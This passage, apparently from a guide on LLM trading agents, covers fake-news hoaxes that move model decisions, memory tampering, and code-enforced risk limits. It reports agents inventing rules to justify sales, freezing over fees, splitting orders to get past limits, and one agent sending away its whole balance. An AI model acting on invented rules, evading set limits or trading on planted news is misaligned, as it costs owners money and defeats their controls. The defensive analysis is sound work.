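| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, 2013, with "the President" for Obama's name | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

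Luna almost always held on the AP and Pentagon reports and answered that the news needed confirmation. It was less cautious about the Emulex release, which looked like a company's own statement. An owner can't rely on a model's scepticism if it varies with the kind of story.

Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of cases when Obama's name was left in the AP tweet. In 98 of the 116 replies where it didn't sell, it named the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Obama's name may also have made the tweet look out of date, but the replies suggest that Gemini mostly remembered the event from its training data. A test that uses only famous hoaxes may measure an agent's memory, which won't protect it against a new hoax, so the test should include invented reports as well.

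### Combining several models

In their October study, Wang and Saxena propose five defences:

- act only on claims that the company itself has signed or filed
- limit how far one unverified item can change a position
- require agreement between independent feeds
- trade less when confidence in the source is low
- have several models analyse the news separately, with another combining their reports before the trading model decides

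In a test on eight stocks, fabricated news items changed 75 per cent of a single agent's decisions. The rate fell to 9 per cent with three analysts and an aggregator, and to 28 per cent with a news analyst followed by a risk reviewer. It was 74 per cent when three analysts debated before the trade, because the discussion produced an apparent consensus around the false story.

The 9 per cent figure is encouraging, but the test did not include genuine breaking news. The trader received a hedged summary and did not act on it, and it might not act on a true report either. Extra models also make every decision slower and more expensive.

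### Provenance

Provenance is verified evidence of where information came from. The weakest provenance check looks only at the name of the source. Wang and Saxena judge that this check would probably have passed all four replayed hoaxes, which came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release distributor.

Excluding whole channels gives slightly stronger protection. The Press Herald reported in 2013 that a Thomson Reuters unit selling machine-readable news left Twitter out of its feeds because posts were too noisy and had too little context. Excluding Twitter would have kept out the AP tweet, but not the Emulex press release or the 2025 Reuters headline.

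The strongest version of this check requires the claim to appear in an official record, such as a filing in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. This causes little delay for earnings news, since Feng and colleagues found that most news items came out after the filing. For an arrest or a factory explosion, a filing may come days later or never, so a program that waits for one will miss the event. A filing also proves only who made the statement, so a company that lies about its accounts will pass the check.

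### Corroboration

Corroboration means waiting for a second, independent source. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published trading-agent designs in September, and none combined corroboration with provenance.

A second outlet may have copied the first. Several news organisations republished the Emulex release before the price collapsed, so a rule requiring two outlets would have let it through. In April 2025, CNBC and Reuters both carried the tariff story, but Reuters had taken it from CNBC. The program should count original sources rather than outlets, and ignore an article that cites another outlet or closely matches its text. This check can still fail when an outlet does not disclose its source, and CNBC would not comment on where it got the tariff story. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a false headline still caused a crash in 88 per cent of runs when the corroboration check failed for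 half of the 400 trading agents.

A price fall does not independently confirm a report either, because the report may have caused it. Feng and colleagues' program can accept an unusual fall as confirmation once two writers have reported a serious problem. In the Emulex case, one fake release caused both several republished reports and a 59 per cent fall. If the program had counted those reports as coming from different writers, it would have sold near the bottom.

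A program that waits for corroboration misses real scoops. When one newspaper uncovers a fraud, other outlets may need days to confirm it independently, and the price will move before they do.

### Smaller trades on single-source news

A program can act on an unconfirmed report but trade less. Suppose it held 96 Emulex shares, worth about $10,000. Selling all of them at $60 during the price drop would have cost $4,392 compared with holding until the close, and selling a quarter would have cost $1,098.

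If the news is true, the smaller trade gives up the same proportion of the benefit. If the stock fell permanently from $60 to $43, a program that sold only a quarter of its shares would lose another $1,224 on the 72 it kept. Trading less reduces the damage from a hoax, but it doesn't make the decision more likely to be right.

This limit should apply to the combined sales triggered by all unconfirmed news about a stock over several days. If it applied to each item separately, four false reports in one day could each trigger the sale of a quarter of the original holding, leaving none of it.

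### Delay

Waiting works because other people check the story in the meantime. The table shows how long the three hoaxes lasted.

| Hoax | First appeared | Exposed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex | 9:30 a.m. | Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29 | 59 minutes |
| AP tweet | 1:07 p.m. | AP reported the hack and prices recovered | about 4 minutes |
| Tariff pause | 10:11 a.m. | CNBC aired the White House denial at 10:33 | 22 minutes |

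The 2025 correction time comes from PolitiFact, which also reported that Reuters withdrew its story. A one-hour wait would have avoided all three hoaxes, though it would have avoided the Emulex hoax by only one minute. With a 45-minute wait, a program would have sold Emulex at 10:15, while the price was still falling.

These hoaxes are a poor guide to how long false news lasts, because they involved famous targets or moved prices so much that someone checked quickly. A false rumour about a small company could last for days. When the wait ends, the program should also fetch the article again and drop it if the publisher has withdrawn it, since a news feed may keep the old version.

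Delay costs the most when the news is true and the price keeps falling. For ordinary earnings news the cost is small, because most of the price move is over by the next open. The example system runs once a day before the market opens, so a one-hour rule would hold back anything published after about 8:30 a.m. until the next morning, unless the builder added a second run at, say, 10:30.

### Matching the evidence to the action

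A false alarm that blocks a purchase only causes a missed trade, while one that triggers a sale can lock in a large loss. The program can therefore require more evidence before actions that could lose more money.

| Action | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| Block a purchase | Any relevant report of a serious problem, immediately |
| Sell up to a quarter of a holding | One identified source, and one hour without a correction |
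| Sell the whole holding | An official filing or notice, or two reports with separate origins, and one hour without a correction |
| Buy because of good news | Not allowed |

Under these rules, a single false report could stop the example system from buying a stock or make it sell a quarter of a holding. To make it sell everything, an attacker would need a false filing or two convincing reports that seemed unrelated, and the story would have to go uncorrected for an hour. Nobody has tested this combination of rules, and the quarter and the hour are judgements based on a few cases.

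The block on purchases should depend on the lowest-scoring relevant item, not the average score. Otherwise an attacker could cancel out a true report of fraud scored at −0.95 with invented good news scored at +0.95, and the program would buy because the average is zero.

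## Recognising how unsupervised execution fails

A false news story can cause losses even when a trading program works as intended. Many other losses start inside the program, and these can grow much faster because a faulty program repeats its mistake until someone stops it. The table sorts these failures by where they arise.

| Where it arises | Signs in the logs | How fast it costs money |
|---|---|---|
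| Data | A price that stops changing, differs from a second feed, or equals a default such as 0 or −1 | From the first trade that uses the wrong number |
| Model | Reasons that mention rules or holdings that don't exist, or the same trade size in every kind of market | Trade by trade, over days or weeks |
| Order construction | A quantity far above normal, or equal to the whole balance | Seconds to minutes |
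| Software deployment | More shares traded than ordered, different versions on different servers, or no activity at all | Minutes, or nothing until the missing part is needed |
| Link to the broker | Rejected orders, orders without a fill, balances that differ from the broker's | Often at the next market open or the next sale |

An investigator can find where a loss began by working backwards from the broker's record. If the broker's fills differ from the program's own record, the link between the two failed. If the order that left the program differs from what the model chose, the fault lies in order construction or deployment. If the model's stated reason refers to something missing from its input, that points to a fault in the model. If the input itself differed from the real market, that points to a fault in the data.

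This works only if the program stores every stage of a trade. *Response to Consultation*, which DX Research Group sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists what to keep. The group has run thousands of trading agents, and its list includes the owner's instructions, the market data, the model version, the proposed action, the result of each check, the order as sent, the broker's reply and the fill.

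### Wrong or missing data

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by trading on test data. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight had used the data in a weekend disaster-recovery test, and one trading desk mistakenly kept using it to generate automatic quotes when the market opened on Monday.

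Each line of such a log looks normal because each quote follows correctly from its input. Finding the error requires comparing the log with a source outside the program, such as a second price feed. Knight had no way to test whether its systems were using stale data.

A missing number can be as dangerous as a wrong one if the code replaces it with a default. With $100,000 in cash and a $100 stock whose ATR is $2, the example system's 10 per cent cap normally limits the order to 100 shares. If the price feed failed and the code used a price of 1 instead, the cap would rise to 10,000 shares. The ATR term would then set the order at 500 shares, which would cost $50,000.

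### Slow decisions

If an agent takes minutes to decide, it trades on prices that are minutes old. TradingAgents, an open-source framework with more than 100,000 GitHub stars, has language models act as analysts, researchers and risk managers who debate before each trade. Wang and Saxena timed five full runs in its fastest configuration and got a median of more than 240 seconds per decision. The released code has no connection to a broker, so this figure excludes the time needed to send and fill an order.

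On an ordinary day, a four-minute delay matters little. A stock with a daily volatility of 1 per cent typically moves about 0.1 per cent in that time, and the move is as likely to help as to hurt. After news, the delay can be expensive. During the 2000 hoax, Emulex fell by an average of $15 every four minutes. If the fall had been steady, an agent that started deciding when the price was $80 would have sold at about $65.

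Delay also weakens a stop-loss that depends on the model. Suppose an agent runs every five minutes and takes four minutes to decide. If the price crosses the stop level just after one run has read the market, the next run starts five minutes later and the sell order goes out after nine. A stop-loss order already placed with the broker avoids this delay.

When a model trades on a stale price, the logs show a long gap between the time of that price and the time of the order. If the program doesn't record both times, the loss looks like ordinary slippage.

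### Misread instructions in DX Terminal Pro

DX Terminal Pro, a trading event that ran for 21 days from 26 February 2026, provides a detailed record of the errors models made when trading real money. DXRG ran the event and wrote the studies about it. The trades and the owners' settings are on a public blockchain, but the agents' prompts and reasoning come from DXRG's internal logs.

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, describe 3,505 vaults, accounts that owners funded with ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. A language-model agent traded each vault in a market of 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them, and paid 2.3 per cent in fees on every trade. All the agents used Qwen3-235B. Each ran 12 to 15 times an hour and had to choose each time whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

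Owners could pause their agent and steer it with written strategies and five sliders for settings such as trading activity and trade size, but they could not choose individual trades. Over the 21 days, the agents made 7.5 million decisions and about 300,000 blockchain transactions, and traded about $20 million.

Before launch, DXRG revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. It ran tests with about 2,000 agents at a time and replayed 3,000 recorded situations. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning by what had driven each decision. These tests exposed five failures.

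Agents justified sales by citing rules that nobody had written, such as "Rule A" or "Hierarchy rule #2". These invented rules appeared in 57 per cent of sell decisions. The prompt included each agent's earlier decisions, so citing an invented rule once could lead the agent to cite it again. DXRG removed legal-sounding wording, told the agents that past decisions were only context, and banned rule names and thresholds that were not in the prompt. The share then fell to 3 per cent.

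Fees kept agents from trading, a failure that DXRG calls fee paralysis. When a sentence about the 2.3 per cent fee was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt, 3 per cent of the reasoning samples mentioned it. That rose to 74 per cent when DXRG moved the sentence to the first paragraph. After DXRG then placed the fee next to the tokens' typical daily moves of 10 to 50 per cent, the share of decisions to do nothing that were mainly about fees fell from 32.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

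Payouts caused a third problem. The event periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders with a share of the leading token. During one elimination, the price of the DOGPANTS token crashed and agents sent 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding could have paid more. The prompt had described the crash before the payout. After DXRG put the payout first, the share of ether that agents had invested rose from 42.9 to 78.0 per cent in the affected test group. The increase is only indirect evidence that the agents understood the payout, because it measures how much they bought.

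Agents also treated suggested numbers as strict targets. DXRG had suggested how often agents should do nothing at each activity setting, and those on the highest setting, 5, traded in 8.3 per cent of decisions, less often than those on 3 (10.7 per cent) or 4 (12.9 per cent). After DXRG replaced the numbers with comparisons in words, trading increased with the setting again. In the live event, agents traded in 2.8 per cent of decisions at the lowest setting and 16.8 per cent at the highest.

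The fifth failure was that some agents treated elapsed time as a trading signal, giving reasons such as "last trade was 6 ticks ago" (a tick is one run). DXRG banned fixed schedules and filtered repeated entries out of the agents' memory. It reports that the behaviour became less common but gives no figures.

All of these before-and-after results come from DXRG's own test groups. For the invented rules, DXRG changed several instructions at once, so the result doesn't show which change worked. The tests also measured how the agents behaved, not whether they made money.

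*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the live event the median vault ended with about 49 per cent of its starting money and 16.2 per cent of vaults made a profit. Owners as a group withdrew 92 per cent of the ether they had deposited, but that figure gives more weight to large vaults and includes money the agents never invested.

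Fee paralysis may have been partly good judgement, because an account that trades its whole balance 30 times, paying a 2.3 per cent fee each time, loses about half of it even if prices never move.

Owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agent to outperform or pick winners. But owners chose their own instructions, and those who gave specific ones may have been better traders. The agents also sometimes rushed into or out of the same token together.

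### Position sizes that ignore risk

From June to August 2026, DXRG ran a second group of agents, mostly with simulated money. They traded perpetual futures, which are leveraged contracts with no expiry date. If the price moves far enough against a position, the exchange liquidates it, closing it before the loss exceeds the money behind it. At a leverage of five, a move of roughly 20 per cent triggers liquidation.

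In their second study, Barton and colleagues split 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by market volatility at purchase. Median leverage was five in every group, although volatility in the top group was almost six times that in the bottom one. The simulated exchange liquidated 0.7 per cent of positions in the calmest group and 4.3 per cent in the most volatile. It liquidated only 205 positions overall, but these accounted for 74 per cent of gross losses.

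Any one of these trades could look reasonable in a log, but a plot of leverage against volatility would be flat.

Changing the prompt did not fix the problem. DXRG asked the model to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents did so in 45 per cent of purchases, but chose the same sizes. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated more often, at a rate of 5.8 per cent against 1.2 per cent for the others. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents stated the distance mainly when they were already trading aggressively. They conclude that the fix has to be in the code that handles orders.

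At a uniform fee, the group had lost $217,000 by late July. Real accounts might have lost more, because the simulation ignored slippage and liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), traces the basket through the bank's systems.

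The order form had one box for the value of a basket and another for the number of index units. The trader meant to sell a $58 million basket but typed 58 million into the box for units, each worth about $7,684. A data fault then hid the mistake. The field the trader used to check the total multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

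At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all of them except those from hard blocks, which traders cannot override and which removed the largest orders. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
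| Refused by the execution system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The execution algorithm was spreading the orders over the day, so it sold only $1.4 billion in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled them. An index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

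The hard blocks applied to each stock separately. A limit on the whole basket, which the bank's New York desk had used since 2013, would have stopped the entire basket. Another control suspended only eight orders. It applied if the stock's price had moved 15 per cent since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile, and never reviewed it.

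The execution system also raised 284 alerts about oversized orders, but the team that normally monitored them was on leave and its cover did not pass them on. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, another team's monitoring software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader noticed the problem first, at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a short position of $800 million instead of the expected long position of about $1.1 billion. The other team sent its warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The two regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total.

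A person approved the order at two pop-ups, so a confirmation step alone does not reliably catch a badly built order. The basket was about 7,700 times as large as the trader intended, and a simple comparison with the desk's usual orders would have revealed the error.

### An agent that gave away its whole balance

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token instead of a tip worth about $300. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents, and its developer, pashpashpash, had added $50,000 to its wallet. The best account is the developer's own, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

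Strangers had created a token in the agent's name and given the agent 5 per cent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. Later the agent's session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit. Before shortening a long conversation, OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to disk, but the crash bypassed that step.

The developer started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent relearned its habit of tipping people who asked for money, but it did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens. When someone asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of the token and then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent everything.

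At the developer's valuation, $300 would have bought about 35,000 tokens, so the agent sent roughly 1,500 times too many. It could have found the right number by subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance afterwards.

Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) gives the loss as about $250,000, the agent's own figure, while the developer puts it at $450,000. SolanaFloor, a cryptocurrency news site, valued the tokens at $441,000 but reported that the recipient sold them for around $40,000. The quoted price overstated what the tokens would fetch because there were too few buyers for that many at once.

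Finder says the agent misread a plain-language instruction, but the developer's account points to lost records, and he found no sign of an attack. An agent trading in a brokerage account could make a similar error, for example by buying 20 shares, reading a balance of 520 and selling all 520. Finder also reviewed the terms of five platforms that offer AI trading agents, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

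An agent's stored records can also be wrong even if it has not crashed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, warns that failures spread through unlogged agent memory, so false information stored one day can drive orders days later. It cites the TradeTrap tests, in which tampering with an agent's records led to a 61 per cent loss and a 92 per cent drawdown, and the account-wide risk control failed.

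Models also make simpler mistakes when they fill in an order. In DXRG's internal test of token swaps, Claude 4 built a correct transaction 87 per cent of the time in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 did so 96 per cent of the time in March 2026, which still left one bad order in 25. Adding DXRG's prompts and checking code raised the later rate to 99.9 per cent.

### Old code on one of Knight's servers

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers. The faulty trading lasted about 45 minutes, so the firm lost roughly $10 million a minute.

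The servers ran Knight's order router, which takes a customer's order and sends smaller orders to exchanges until the customer's order is filled. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

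In 2012 Knight added code for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for retail orders. The code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag started the new code on the seven updated servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

The eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending orders to fill them long after they were complete, which resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of some stocks and a $3.15 billion short position in others. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price changed by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the volume.

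The first signs came before the market opened, when an internal system began sending emails at 8:01 a.m. containing the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff, who generally didn't review such messages. After the 9:30 open, unmatched trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The main risk screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

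Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, because the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

The clearest sign of the failure would have been a mismatch between the orders entering Knight's router and those leaving it, but Knight did not compare them. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market (SEC, 2013).

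Some deployment failures cause no activity. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that used live prices and a simulated-money account. For days, all four of its strategies had the status "draft", so the program never activated their stop-losses, even though every screen displayed the strategies normally. The operator found the error manually. If the account had held real money, the mistake would have cost nothing until a price fell below the level of one of the missing stops.

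The example system could hide a similar failure. It emails its owner after each trade, so a day without an email may mean either that no stock met the conditions or that the scheduled job never ran.

### Rejections, late fills and duplicates

An exchange can also reject an order outright. In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the day's closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The PRA found that the exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit.

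Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and entered the first 2 million shares in the closing auction with no price limit. They did not see until after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, costing Citigroup $2.7 million. The monitoring screen did not link the two orders or list the largest alerts first.

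Unclear labels cause subtler errors. Zhang reports that AllPath once gave the time it submitted an order as the time of the fill, which led to a 17-hour misunderstanding. The example system sends its orders before the market opens, so the same mistake could lead its owner to think it had already sold a stock overnight. Success rates can also mislead. DXRG reports that 99.9 per cent of DX Terminal Pro's transactions settled, but it counts only those that had passed its checks.

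A crash can also make a program repeat an order. AllPath marks each chat message from its operator as handled before acting on it, so it cannot propose the same order twice when it restarts after a crash. The operator has to resend any message the crash interrupted.

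## Setting limits that the model cannot override

Several of the failures in the previous section would have cost far less if a simple program had checked each order against a few fixed limits before sending it. When trades execute without supervision, the builder has to write these checks in code that the model cannot change or bypass.

### The model proposes and separate software decides

DXRG recommends that a model only propose an action, and that deterministic software outside the model decide whether the exact order may go out. Deterministic software always gives the same answer for the same input. The software should check the final message to the broker, because an error can enter after the model has chosen, for example when the sizing code reads 1 per cent as 1.

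In practice, the model outputs a symbol, a side, a quantity and a price. A second program fetches its own prices and account balances, runs the checks, and either sends the order or rejects it and logs the reason. Only this program holds the broker's credentials. Zhang's AllPath applies this separation to its chat agent, which can queue a proposed order but cannot place it, edit the strategy files or approve its own proposals.

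The weaker alternative is to write the limit into the prompt, such as "never put more than 10 per cent of the account in one stock". A model may nearly always follow this rule, but an agent that makes 300 decisions a day and breaks it once in 1,000 decisions will break it about twice a week. An attacker's text also reaches the model through the prompt, as the rule does. When DXRG told its futures agents to calculate their distance from liquidation, they chose the same position sizes as before. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a prediction-market agent that, for this reason, keeps its limits out of the prompt and enforces them through separate services that check every order.

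Losses can still slightly exceed limits set in code. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports on four agents that declared a risk budget for each position. Overall, 97.5 per cent of losses stayed within budget, and there was one breach of a position limit. One in 20 of each agent's losses was at least 1.02 to 1.14 times the declared budget, depending on the agent. An owner who can't afford to lose more than $1,000 on a trade should therefore set the budget somewhat lower.

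### Checks on the order itself

The first check compares the order with a list of authorised instruments. In the example system, the list would contain its roughly 100 stocks, and the system could buy them or sell no more than the account holds. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry association FIA, says systems should block any instrument that has no size limit, so one table can hold both the list and the limits. A builder can choose the stocks by how heavily they trade. In a stock that turns over $10 million a day, a $10,000 order is a thousandth of the day's trading and will barely move the price.

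Options need a stricter rule because the value of an order is a poor guide to its risk. A put option gives its owner the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, and whoever sold the put must buy them. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, describe an agent that sells a put at $100 and buys another at $95 for protection. The trade brings in $100 and can lose at most $400, but without the second put it could lose $9,900. The seller of a call, which gives its owner the right to buy, can lose an unlimited amount unless the seller owns the shares. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the largest possible loss on the whole order and on each part of it, then reject any order that exceeds the account's cap. A program that trades only stocks can leave options off its list of permitted instruments.

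The second check is whether the price data are fresh. FIA suggests looking at the time since the last update, the previous price, the gap between buying and selling quotes, and the distance from an average price. If any of these looks wrong, the program should block orders and alert someone. The maximum age of a quote can come from the stock's volatility. A US trading day has 390 minutes, so

typical move in t minutes = daily volatility × √(t / 390)

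With a daily volatility of 2 per cent, the price typically moves 0.25 per cent in about six minutes. If the owner can accept an error of that size, the program can use prices up to six minutes old. A feed that normally updates every second allows a much tighter limit, which is safer because prices move faster after news. A program that runs before the market opens should check that its last closing price is from the last trading day.

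A price collar rejects an order whose price is too far from a reference price. A market order has no price to compare, so the program has to send limit orders. The collar should be wide enough for the normal movement between the decision and the fill. By the formula above, a stock with 2 per cent daily volatility typically moves 0.1 per cent in a minute, so a collar of 0.5 per cent would seldom block a sound order sent at once. The example system sends its orders before the open, so its collar has to allow for overnight gaps. A collar of twice the daily volatility, or 4 per cent for this stock, would suit it better.

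A collar's reference price matters as much as its width. A collar around the latest price moves down with a crash, so it would have allowed a sale of Emulex at $43. The UK text of the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires collars both on each order and over a period of time. A 10 per cent collar around the previous day's average would have blocked the Emulex sale. But it would also stop an account from selling a stock that had fallen for a good reason, so a person should review the sales it blocks.

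The fourth check limits the order's value in dollars and its volume in shares. A program needs both because a wrong price would distort the value it calculates but wouldn't affect the share limit during trading. The builder can set the limits by adding a small margin to the largest order the strategy could legitimately produce. The example system spends at most 10 per cent of its cash on a purchase, so with $100,000 in cash the limits could be $11,000 and, for a $50 stock, 220 shares. A person or a separate program should update the share limits from time to time, using prices from a second feed.

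Past orders are a poor basis for these limits when a language model chooses the size, because its next choice may be very different from its previous ones. The EU markets regulator ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) tells firms to consider the full range of signals their systems might act on, including those from non-deterministic technology. A limit based on how much the account can afford to lose avoids this problem.

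### Checks on the whole account

A total-exposure limit covers everything the account holds or may soon hold:

holdings + unfilled buy orders + new order ≤ limit

FIA stresses that the sum must include unfilled orders, because all of them may fill. An account that can go short should add the sizes of its long and short positions. Otherwise, $50,000 of one stock and a $50,000 short position in another would count as zero.

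The owner can set the limit by dividing the largest loss they could bear by the largest fall the account should survive. On 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 fell by about 20 per cent. An owner who could bear a loss of $20,000 on such a day can hold $20,000 / 0.20, or $100,000, of stocks that fall as much as the market.

The account also needs a limit for each stock, because a single company can lose most of its value overnight. *Beyond Forecasting* adds a cap on all contracts that depend on the same event. A stock program can similarly limit its holdings in each industry, which helps when a model keeps picking similar companies.

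The daily loss limit compares the account's current value, including losses on open positions, with its value at the previous close. An account with a 10 per cent annual volatility target typically moves 0.63 per cent a day. If returns were normally distributed, a 1 per cent loss limit would trigger about 14 times a year and a 2 per cent limit about once in five years. Real markets have more extreme days than this, but 2 per cent, or $2,000 on a $100,000 account, is a reasonable start. FIA recommends alerts before the account reaches the limit. After a breach, the program should at least stop buying, and the owner needs a separate rule for open positions.

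Simulations suggest that loss limits work better against falling prices than against false news. In their September study, Wang and Saxena capped each simulated agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3 per cent of the value of a full position. In a crash that the agents did not start, 400 agents copying DeepSeek V4 Flash's decisions deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent, and the limits brought it back to 9.2 per cent. After a fake headline, the limits reduced the fall less, from 9.6 to 3.6 per cent, because the agents sold before any of them had lost money.

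### Checks on speed and repetition

A message limit counts the new orders, changes and cancellations a program sends in a given time. The example system makes one decision a day on each of about 100 stocks, so it should never send more than about 100 new orders a day. A limit of 15 messages a minute would delay a busy morning run by a few minutes at most. But the limit must not block cancellations, because an operator needs them most when the program is malfunctioning. FIA makes the same exception.

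A repeated-execution throttle disables the program after it has made the same trade a set number of times, until an authorised person turns it back on. FIA leaves the number to the trader because it depends on the strategy. The example system never buys a stock it already holds, so a second purchase of the same stock on the same day probably means something has gone wrong. A throttle of three allows a harmless retry. A trading agent that builds up positions gradually needs a higher number, such as slightly more than the most repeats in a normal week. The throttle should count purchases by stock rather than look for identical orders, because otherwise a bug that changes the quantity by one share each time would not trigger it.

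### Hard and soft blocks

A soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss, unlike the hard blocks that stopped part of Citigroup's basket. It has a lower threshold than a hard block, and ESMA recommends requiring a deliberate action to dismiss it, such as entering the order again. The Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings in one pop-up, which shows why a single click is not enough.

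In unsupervised execution, a soft block works only if a person receives the warning. If the model can dismiss it, the order can go through without anyone reviewing it. The program can hold the order, message the owner and cancel the order if nobody replies within, say, 30 minutes. This works well for purchases, since the owner only misses a trade. For sales, the owner has to decide in advance whether the program should sell or hold if nobody replies.

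ESMA says that a trader should not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit. *Resilience of Trading Systems* allows exceptions for one trade at a time, provided that the firm's risk management staff check the trade and a designated person authorises it. Someone who runs a program alone can approximate this with a rule that any looser limit takes effect the next day, so that they can't loosen it on the spot in a falling market.

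Traders can also get around a hard block by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones, and ESMA says that firms must prevent this. A language model may do the same without intending to evade the limit. If an agent proposes a $30,000 purchase and learns that the order limit is $11,000, it may then propose three $10,000 purchases, each of which passes the order check. The limit on the total position in that stock would stop the second purchase.

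ESMA expects firms to count how often each block triggers and to use that count when they revise the block. If a hard block triggers every week, either the limit is too tight or something earlier in the order chain is faulty. If a block never triggers, the builder should check that it can, since it may not be connected to the orders. Knight Capital's $2 million limit had this fault.

### Parent orders and their slices

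A program often splits a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders to avoid moving the price. ESMA expects firms to apply value and volume limits to both, and to check the running total of the child orders against the parent.

Suppose an agent mistakenly decides to buy $60,000 of one stock, and the execution code sends 12 slices of $5,000. An $11,000 limit rejects the purchase at once if it applies to the parent order, but lets all of it through if it applies only to slices. If the parent is instead a correct $10,000 order in ten slices of $1,000, a loop in the execution code may keep sending slices after the tenth, which is the kind of error Knight's router made. The parent and every slice pass the limit, so only the running total reveals the error, on the eleventh slice.

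### A runaway buy order

An $11,000 limit on each order would not, on its own, stop a bug that resends the same $10,000 purchase every second. In an account with $100,000 in cash and a margin facility, which lets the owner borrow from the broker to buy stock, the program would send 60 orders worth $600,000 in a minute.

The broker would probably stop the orders sooner, because US rules limit initial leverage on stock to two times. The account can therefore buy $200,000 of stock, and the broker should refuse the twenty-first order. By then the account has borrowed $100,000 and holds only one stock. If that stock falls by 10 per cent, the owner loses $20,000, a fifth of the account. The table shows where each control would stop the orders if it were the only one besides the per-order limit.

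| Control | Orders sent in the first minute | Stock bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | $600,000, if the broker allowed it |
| Broker's margin limit | 20 | $200,000 |
| Message limit of 15 a minute | 15 | $150,000 |
| Total-exposure limit of $100,000 | 10 | $100,000 |
| Throttle of three purchases per stock | 3 | $30,000 |
| Limit of $11,000 per stock | 1 | $10,000 |

The message limit only slows a faulty program, which could send another 15 orders in the next minute. The throttle keeps the program off until a person has checked it.

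The exposure limit stops the bug at $100,000 only if it counts unfilled orders. If it counts only filled orders, and the broker's reports arrive five seconds late, the program doesn't receive the report of the tenth purchase until the fifteenth second. By then it has sent 14 orders, worth $140,000. Unique order identifiers would not help if the bug creates a new one for each order.

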